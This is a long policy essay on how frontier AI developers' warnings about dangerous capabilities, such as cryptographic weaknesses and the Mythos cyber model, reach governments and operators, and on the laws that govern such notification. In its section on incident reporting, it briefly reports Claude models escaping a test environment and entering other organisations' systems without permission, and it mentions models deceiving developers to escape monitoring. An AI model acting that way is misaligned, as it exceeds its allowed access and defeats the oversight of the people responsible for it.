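# Turning AI Developers' Warnings to Governments into Preparation

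## What a lab warning is and how it can end in awareness alone

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model before releasing it and sometimes find a danger that nobody outside the company knows about. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had already told the US government. By then the government had urged a faster move to newer encryption, but a weak algorithm stays in use, even after the government knows about it, until someone at a bank or a hospital removes it.

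People who study wars and disasters call it the warning–response gap when someone receives a warning but fails to take useful action on it. The gap is much older than AI, but AI developers' warnings are new in that they come from private companies and concern what the companies' own products can do.

### What a developer can know before anyone else

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the testers give the model some software and a security researcher's tools, then see whether it finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* gives two examples of what such work can find. Using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already shown could find and exploit software flaws on its own, the company's researchers found an attack that significantly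 weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

The developer learns these things first because, until release, the model runs only where the developer lets it run. A government agency can test it if the developer grants access, but a hospital can't test it at all. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". The developer's head start lasts from the test result to the release, plus however long other developers need to build something as good, and can easily be weeks or months. In the cryptography case, outsiders can't work out how long it was because the two companies haven't disclosed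 their exact discovery dates.

Still, a test result falls well short of a forecast of harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on earlier work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda to argue that even sophisticated evaluations fail to capture how risk develops against real adversaries. The developer also has only part of the information a full warning needs. It knows what the model did in the test, but a water company is more likely to know whether it runs the vulnerable software and what would happen if that software stopped working.

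### Awareness and preparatory action

A pre-deployment notification is information about a model's capabilities or risks that a developer gives a government before releasing the model, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The report to the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses was an example.

Awareness means that the recipient knows of the danger but nothing that limits the harm has changed. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If the director of a water utility read the letter, believed it and raised it with the board, but the utility still runs the same unpatched control software, the warning has produced only awareness.

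A preparatory action is a step taken before harm occurs that would reduce that harm. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a large one by moving their own systems to newer encryption. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, instead of several years out.

A rough way to tell awareness from preparation is to ask whether an attack six months from now would do less damage than if the warning had never arrived. Briefings and statements of concern fail this test. A list of every place where an organisation uses an old algorithm is a harder case. The list doesn't stop an attack, and the organisation still has to replace the algorithm, but the list shortens that job, so it probably counts as preparation, if only just.

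Intelligence services also communicate threats in order to prompt and enable an informed response, according to National Intelligence University (2024). Proposals for AI reporting can aim for less. Kolt and colleagues name three goals: raising awareness of risks, encouraging developers to adopt safer practices, and giving policymakers enough visibility to respond. Their proposed reports would go to government bodies, other developers and independent experts, but not to operators, the organisations that run hospitals, banks, water and power. A report could therefore reach every intended recipient without any water utility making changes.

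### The steps from a finding to work done

Seven things have to happen between a dangerous capability and a safer hospital.

1. Testers make the finding, which means looking for the capability and pushing the model hard enough to see it.
2. Somebody words it. A test score has to become a statement about what could happen, to whom, and what they can do.
3. The developer sends it to an office able to handle it. Kolt and colleagues ask for recipients with secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence, and they admit that governments will need time to build that combination.
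4. The recipient believes it.
5. The recipient weighs it against the cost of acting, in money, disruption and the embarrassment of a false alarm.
6. The recipient passes it to people who can act, since a security agency doesn't run the local power station.
7. Those people do the work.

The cryptography warning got through some of these quickly. The companies reported their finding, and the government evidently believed it. On December 2, three US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three were the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive government networks; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian government and operators defend theirs; and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

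The wording caused more confusion. The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA told the owners of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The two messages are compatible, but not obviously so. By the next morning, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still hurry to replace it.

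A worse confusion arose when *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's push to separate research that Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. On December 5 the two companies explained that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to that research and did not affect the new standards. For three days, a careful reader of the trade press could have concluded that the new standards were in doubt and reasonably put off adopting them. It is unknown whether anyone did.

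The NSA did better at handing its warning to people who can act. According to Otto, its advisory sets out tasks: list the public-key algorithms in use, identify equipment that nobody can patch, and move secure web connections to the TLS 1.3 protocol. But the agency wrote its guidance mainly for the owners of classified and military systems and their contractors. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security vendor, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff would find the change hardest. Vendors have a commercial interest in such warnings, but he is very probably right.

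Each step depends on what the previous one delivers, so one failure is enough to leave nothing prepared. As a hypothetical example, if each of the seven steps independently succeeds nine times in ten, all of them succeed about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If the handover to operators succeeds only two times in ten and the other steps are unchanged, that falls to about 11%. Perfect testing would then increase it only to about 12%, while raising the handover to nine in ten would restore it to 48%.

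In practice, the steps aren't independent. An agency that trusts a developer will probably also pass its warnings on faster. A warning can also get around a blocked step, since an engineer may hear from a colleague or a newspaper what the official channel never delivered. These complications affect the calculation, but a strong step still can't make up for a broken one. Organisations also tend to mistake their own step for the whole job. In emergency management, a body that detects a hazard has often considered its duty done once it has told the next office.

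### The warning–response problem

Preventive diplomacy is the attempt to settle a conflict before it turns violent. Specialists in the field disagreed about its scope and methods, but they all held that prevention has no chance without early warning. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, Alexander George and Jane Holl (1997) agreed that warning is necessary but argued that better warning does not by itself produce a response. A foreign ministry can have early and accurate notice of a civil war and still do nothing if every option is expensive, unpopular or at odds with what it is already doing.

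This matters because people naturally respond to a failed warning by asking for a better one, which misdirects their effort if the problem was the cost of acting or the handover. Mengesha finds a similar problem in the safety policies that frontier developers publish. These policies describe capability tests and when a developer will withhold a model in detail, but give little detail on how developers, governments and operators would respond together once prevention had failed. He explains that whoever pays for readiness bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone.

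Historical cases partly support George and Holl. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They argue that in all three cases US intelligence produced unambiguous warning, which presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise because they were pursuing policies at odds with it. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, divides the success of a warning into the quality of the analysis, its communication and the receptiveness of decision-makers, so a warning process could do well on one and badly on another. She applies this scheme to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea.

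We can't tell from this literature how often sound warnings are wasted. Ikani chose her cases to illustrate the scheme, and she herself complains that scholars have concentrated on isolated failures. Warnings that worked also lead to fewer inquiries. The literature does show that sound warnings can be wasted even when the warners are competent and the governments are well funded. Ikani also objects to classing warnings as plain successes or failures. Her objection applies to AI too, since a notification that leads only half the hospitals in a country to patch their systems is still worthwhile.

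### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing, without details of its time, place or form. Tactical warning is specific enough about time, place or method to direct a particular action. The August letter was strategic because it warned hospitals and water plants that attacks were coming without naming a flaw or an attacker. A tactical warning would tell a hospital that criminals are exploiting a specific flaw in a specific version of its records software, and that it should install the fix tonight.

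A government can have strategic warning without tactical warning. Small Wars Journal points out that, under the CIA's definition, Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise because Washington had long known of Japan's ambitions in the Pacific. The Iranian revolution of 1979 counts as a strategic surprise.

How specific a warning is affects what a recipient can reasonably do. Strategic warning can justify steps that are cheap or useful in any case, such as training staff or listing equipment, but shutting down a hospital's network requires something more definite. Developers' notifications tend to fall in between, because they are fairly exact about method but vague about time and target. Secrecy can make them vaguer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government details of weaknesses in some cryptography but told the public only that the weaknesses exist. This keeps the details from attackers, but it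 also leaves operators with whom the government hasn't shared them with little more than a strategic warning.

### How AI warnings differ from warnings of weather and war

Unlike a weather service, a frontier AI developer makes the hazard it warns about and can delay it. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it also limited the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The developer therefore has partial control over lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the arrival of the danger, and an official who receives a notification can ask the developer to wait. The risk is that everyone treats the delay as the response, when a month's delay protects people for only that month if no operator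 patches anything during it.

Warners who help create the hazard are also in an awkward position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the signatories of the August letter predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks while AI companies, including some of the signatories, kept building models able to carry them out. The cryptography case is a little different because the weaknesses were already in the mathematics, and the companies had built the means of finding them.

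AI also differs from weather and war in its timing. A hurricane or an invasion comes on a particular day, whereas a developer warns of a capability that others will acquire at different times. The developer has it first, followed perhaps by a few trusted testers, a rival company, a foreign laboratory and a criminal group. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". One developer's restraint delays some of these groups but not others.

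So lead time differs for each attacker, and for most of them nobody knows what it is. For encrypted data it may already have partly run out, because someone who records traffic today can read it once a working attack exists. Unlike a storm warning, a lab warning is never followed by an all-clear, because an operator who gets through the winter without an attack has learned very little about whether one will come in the spring.

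## What developers tell governments before releasing a model

Several separate arrangements govern what frontier developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities: an American executive order, testing agreements with two government institutes, laws in California and New York, and the European Union's AI Act. No single law requires every frontier developer to report such a capability before release. The arrangements differ in what a developer reports, to which body, when, and whether reporting is voluntary. The body that receives a report is usually required to do very little with it.

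Some of these rules also cover incidents that have already happened. Incident reports can help prevent a second incident, but only a pre-deployment notification gives anyone time to prepare for the first incident.

In October 2023, US President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained models with more than a set amount of computing power to report their training plans and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has required such reports since.

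### The order of June 2026

The main American channel is now the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump signed it on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. It gave a group of agencies until August 1 to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

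The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

So the government receives access to a model and can test it for itself, but the order doesn't specifically provide for developers to hand over their own test results. Anthropic and OpenAI's report about weak cryptography is probably the most useful thing either company told the government this year, yet the order doesn't mention reports of that kind.

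The White House order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners are due to get it, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to supply its trusted partners on September 1 and the public on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2, 60 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government three days would also be within the order's terms.

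The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury Secretary had to form by July 2 with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators can join voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This is the part of the order closest to the work that protects a hospital, but the order doesn't connect it to the testing of new models. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the clearinghouse. Treasury, the NSA and CISA are involved in both the testing and the clearinghouse, so they could easily pass the finding on if they chose to.

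The order gives agencies many other tasks. CISA had 30 days to issue directives speeding up the defence of civilian federal systems, and guidance to help operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, and the personnel office had to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. These tasks at least begin to prepare for new models, but they all run from the date the order was signed, not from when a developer hands over a model. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so an operator that was not informed would have no claim.

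### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the agencies met the August 1 deadline but that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A few details came out after a meeting with technology companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. If so, the exemption covers models that nobody can withdraw once they are released, although cheaper models are presumably less capable.

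CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework's text was unpublished. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and no later report suggests that this has changed.

Governments have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold, and an attacker could learn what the government considers feasible. It's less clear why the procedure has to be secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether their model is likely to need review.

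Without such a screen, a developer that hasn't seen the framework may not know that it needs to notify the government of anything. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that large companies received. Congress has a similar problem. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that lawmakers need the whole framework to turn any of it into law.

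### Whether developers can refuse

Developers can legally release a model without government approval. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the order could hardly have done otherwise, because a compulsory scheme needs a basis in statute, the order doesn't cite one, and the courts would quickly block a scheme that lacked it.

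The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

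Both arguments can be right, since one is about legal authority and the other about incentives. The evidence for the second comes from only two companies over a few weeks, and Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare article on the framework, so the two count as one opinion. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. A developer's lawyers would probably advise it to cooperate.

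Informal pressure makes warnings less useful because outsiders can't see the terms. The choice of trusted partners matters a great deal because early access to a model also gives them early notice of what it can do. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hypothetically give one political party's committee early access and refuse the other's. A more likely problem is that officials would choose large, well-staffed companies they already know and leave out organizations such as county water systems.

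### Testing agreements in Washington and London

CAISI, the centre in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, has separate agreements with developers, which are also voluntary. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It signed more in May 2026.

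The June order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. It doesn't name CAISI, and it requires only that the Commerce Department be consulted, through the standards agency that houses CAISI. A developer may therefore deal with two federal bodies about the same model: CAISI, which can discuss its methods fairly openly, and the NSA, which mostly can't. This may be sensible, since the NSA knows more about real attacks and CAISI has more practice in testing models, but it's somewhat unclear which of them would be expected to issue a warning.

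The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, also relies on developers to give it access to their models, because no British statute requires them to. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Such tests give the developer an expert second opinion and the government its own findings to act on. Neither institute has a published duty to tell a hospital or a bank what it finds.

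Conner says it is an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British operators could lose the benefit of their own government's early testing, although they run much of the same software as American operators.

### What the law requires in California, New York and Europe

State and European laws mostly require developers to publish documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks.

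California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report can come out on the day of release, so it need not give anyone advance notice. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

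SB 53 also has a less well-known provision that comes closer to a warning. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can receive these summaries before a model is released. But they cover risks from the company's internal use, so they might not include a finding that criminals could use the model to attack power stations. The office must keep the summaries confidential.

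New York's legislature amended the state's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act has the earliest deadline of these rules. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of knowing that it will. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. When planning the training, a developer can usually predict how many operations it will take, so the Commission may receive the notice months before release. But the notice is at best a strategic warning that a large model is coming, because nobody can test the model's capabilities until the developer has finished training it.

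Developers give more detail later, under the Code of Practice, which they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. The report covers the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose. In some circumstances they can send an interim report by that deadline and the full one up to 15 working days later, so the most informative document in the European system can arrive after the model is released.

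| Channel | What the developer provides | Recipient | When | Compulsory? | What the recipient must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Access to the model for cyber testing | US government; the NSA decides whether the model is covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | No, but there is pressure to cooperate | Decide whether the model is covered, with no deadline |
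| CAISI agreements | Access to the model | CAISI | Before and after release | No | No published duty |
| UK AISI access | Access to the model | UK AISI | Before release, by arrangement | No | No legal duty |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | At or before release | Yes | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes, for large developers | Keep it confidential |
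| New York RAISE Act | Documents similar to California's | The public and a new state office | Similar to California's | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | No duty to alert operators |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk test | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will | Yes | Keep a public list of such models |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report on risks and safeguards | AI Office | By release, sometimes up to 15 working days later | Only for signatories | No duty to act on it |

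None of these laws clearly required the December report on cryptography, which concerned a finding that unreleased models had made about mathematics other people use. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have reported the finding because they thought they should.

### Reports of incidents that have already happened

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much tighter. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours to report an incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such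 as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

What developers must report depends heavily on what counts as an incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Near misses like these give outsiders valuable early warning. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definitions in the two state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring. An escape that caused no such harm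 and involved no deception might well fall outside both laws.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from earlier in 2026, would have dropped the requirement of actual harm and left out the cases of deception.

### The September commitments

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the president. Its title, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Mascellino summarises it, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and then an external auditor check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. No report goes to the government, so the accord isn't really a notification rule, though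 people have described it as a new safety regime.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

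The accord could still improve warnings indirectly. An auditor may notice a capability that the company missed, or push the company to take a worrying result more seriously. The board would then decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

### What three bills would add

As of early December, Congress was considering three serious proposals, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation system, and the government could block dangerous models.

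The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have required model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. That version would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

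Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up full licensing, under which no advanced model could go on sale without approval. Independent organisations would test the models, as they would under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Of the three, it would change early warning the most, because officials would no longer depend on a developer to decide that a result was worth reporting. They could also see the result while the model was still in use only inside the company, which is when Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses. The drawback is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill were enacted in March 2027, they would start in September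 2028.

All of this also needs staff. Commenting on a related proposal for checks before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that such checks would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It added that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the act would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. This would at least have made CAISI harder to abolish.

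### What recipients must do

The rules in California, New York and the EU largely put duties on the sender and almost none on the recipient. The June order puts no duties on developers and a long list on agencies, but the agencies' duties are to build things by a certain date. Once they have built them, they have to do almost nothing when they receive a notification.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it and, from January 2027, publish an anonymized summary each year. It may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. Because the summary is anonymized and can come out up to a year after an incident, it won't help a hospital decide what to patch immediately.

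A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. The report itself would trigger this duty on the recipient. Notification would help Congress with oversight, but it would not by itself alert the people who run facilities such as power stations.

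Licensing would create a different kind of duty, because a regulator would have to decide whether to approve each model. But the regulator could refuse a licence, delay the release by two months and consider the matter closed without any operator learning which of its systems the model had broken into during testing.

The clearest exception is in the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. When a national authority receives a report of a serious incident involving one of these systems, it must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must also tell the Commission immediately. This shows that legislators can set a deadline for the recipient of a report, but they haven't set one for frontier models. The existing deadline covers harm that has already occurred, and the high-risk rules have yet to take effect.

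A few things weaken the conclusion a little. The unpublished American framework may contain duties to respond, although an operator can hardly rely on a duty it can't read. Agencies also have general responsibilities under other laws, and CISA would normally warn operators about a serious flaw whether or not an AI rule required it. Officials can also act without a notification rule, as the NSA did when it published its advice on encryption in December. And if an agency had to pass on every alarming test result, it might overwhelm operators with warnings they couldn't use.

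The case for letting officials decide whether to pass on a warning is strongest when the warning is vague or its details would help attackers, and much weaker when a test has identified a particular product that thousands of utilities run. Even then, requiring officials to pass the warning on would not ensure that the problem gets fixed. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch by a given date, but it has no such power over a private hospital or a city waterworks, which would still have to find the money and staff to act on the warning.

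## The Mythos warning of April 2026 and what governments did with it

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced on April 7, 2026, is probably the best publicly documented case of how governments respond when a frontier developer warns them about a dangerous capability. Officials heard about it early, took it seriously and held many meetings. It is less clear how much of this reached the people who patch software.

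Many of the events fall between awareness and preparatory action, and the table marks these as organisation. When a government sets up a clearinghouse, or a developer gives a water company access to a model, no systems have been fixed yet, but somebody is in a better position to fix them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 7 | Anthropic briefs senior US officials; the vice president and Treasury secretary call technology executives | Awareness |
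| April 7 | Anthropic gives about 50 organisations the model for defence | Organisation, then preparatory action as they fix flaws |
| April | Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs; officials ask banks to scan for flaws | Awareness, with some preparatory action at large banks |
| April | The NSA uses the model | Unclear, because its purpose is secret |
| April 21 | CISA has had a briefing but has no access | Awareness |
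| April 28 | California sends out a bulletin | Awareness |
| May 7–8 | Anthropic briefs federal technology chiefs | Awareness |
| May 22 | Anthropic reports patches for 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws | Preparatory action |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Organisation |
| June 2 | President Trump signs the executive order | Organisation |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models | Setback, because defenders lose them too |
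| June 22 | Five allied cyber agencies issue a joint warning | Awareness |
| By July 6 | CISA scans government code with Mythos | Preparatory action, if agencies fix the flaws |
| July 14 | The White House launches a coordination group | Organisation |
| August 27 | More than 100 companies publish an open letter | Awareness |
| November 24 | Britain's cyber agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | Harm, though of a simpler kind than Mythos made possible |

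### What Anthropic found and whom it told

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers had the model search widely used software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

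Maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave details only of flaws that had been patched. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints for many of the unpatched flaws, which will let it prove later what it knew without helping anyone exploit them now.

Governments had evidence beyond the company's own claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* noted. Experts still dispute how far ahead of other models it was, although Epoch AI's *Are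 Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a major advance in writing exploits.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on both attack and defence before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The company hasn't given a date for the briefings, but many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. If the spokesperson counted that use as external release, officials had probably been briefed by March. According to two anonymous sources, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about a week before the announcement with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and two security companies, and discussed how to respond if AI began to favour attackers.

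### Access for defenders

Anthropic decided against a general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

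This was an attempt to use the developer's head start to give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027). The head start was less secure than this estimate suggests. Within about two weeks of the launch, news outlets reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access.

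Most of the first partners were companies that make software, and few run power stations or hospitals. There is a good argument for starting with software makers, because one repair to Linux can protect every hospital that installs the update. This approach works less well for older industrial equipment. Chris Grove of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios for *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that patching the technology on a cargo ship or a cell tower isn't as easy as running a software update. Axios also found that companies specialising in infrastructure security had little presence in the first rollout.

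### Banks, the NSA and CISA in April

Around the time of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. According to heise online, officials also asked banks with access to the model to use it to look for vulnerabilities. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley reportedly had access. Of the government's responses in April, this one came closest to preparation. Unlike a rural hospital, the banks had the model, a specific task, large security departments and a request from officials who help oversee them.

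The NSA also had Mythos, but Axios' *Scoop* on this could not establish how the agency was using it. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws, but an intelligence agency might equally want to find flaws in other people's systems.

Some of the work was defensive. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and found vulnerabilities within hours, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official added that the model hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a more alarming claim at a June 11 hearing, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Neither account includes the number of flaws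 the agencies then fixed.

CISA was in a much worse position. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but Axios reported on April 21 that it didn't have access to the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that resources were "more limited than I would like". The nominee for permanent director had been waiting over a year for Senate confirmation.

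Security teams at operators often rely on CISA to tell them which threats matter most. The agency could have given useful general advice without running the model itself, but ranking threats is harder from a briefing. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios that meetings with industry need people to turn the results into policy and talk to operators. Otherwise, he said, "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time".

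It was also somewhat unclear who was in charge of the response. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly leading it, but Lawfare later questioned whether his office was.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

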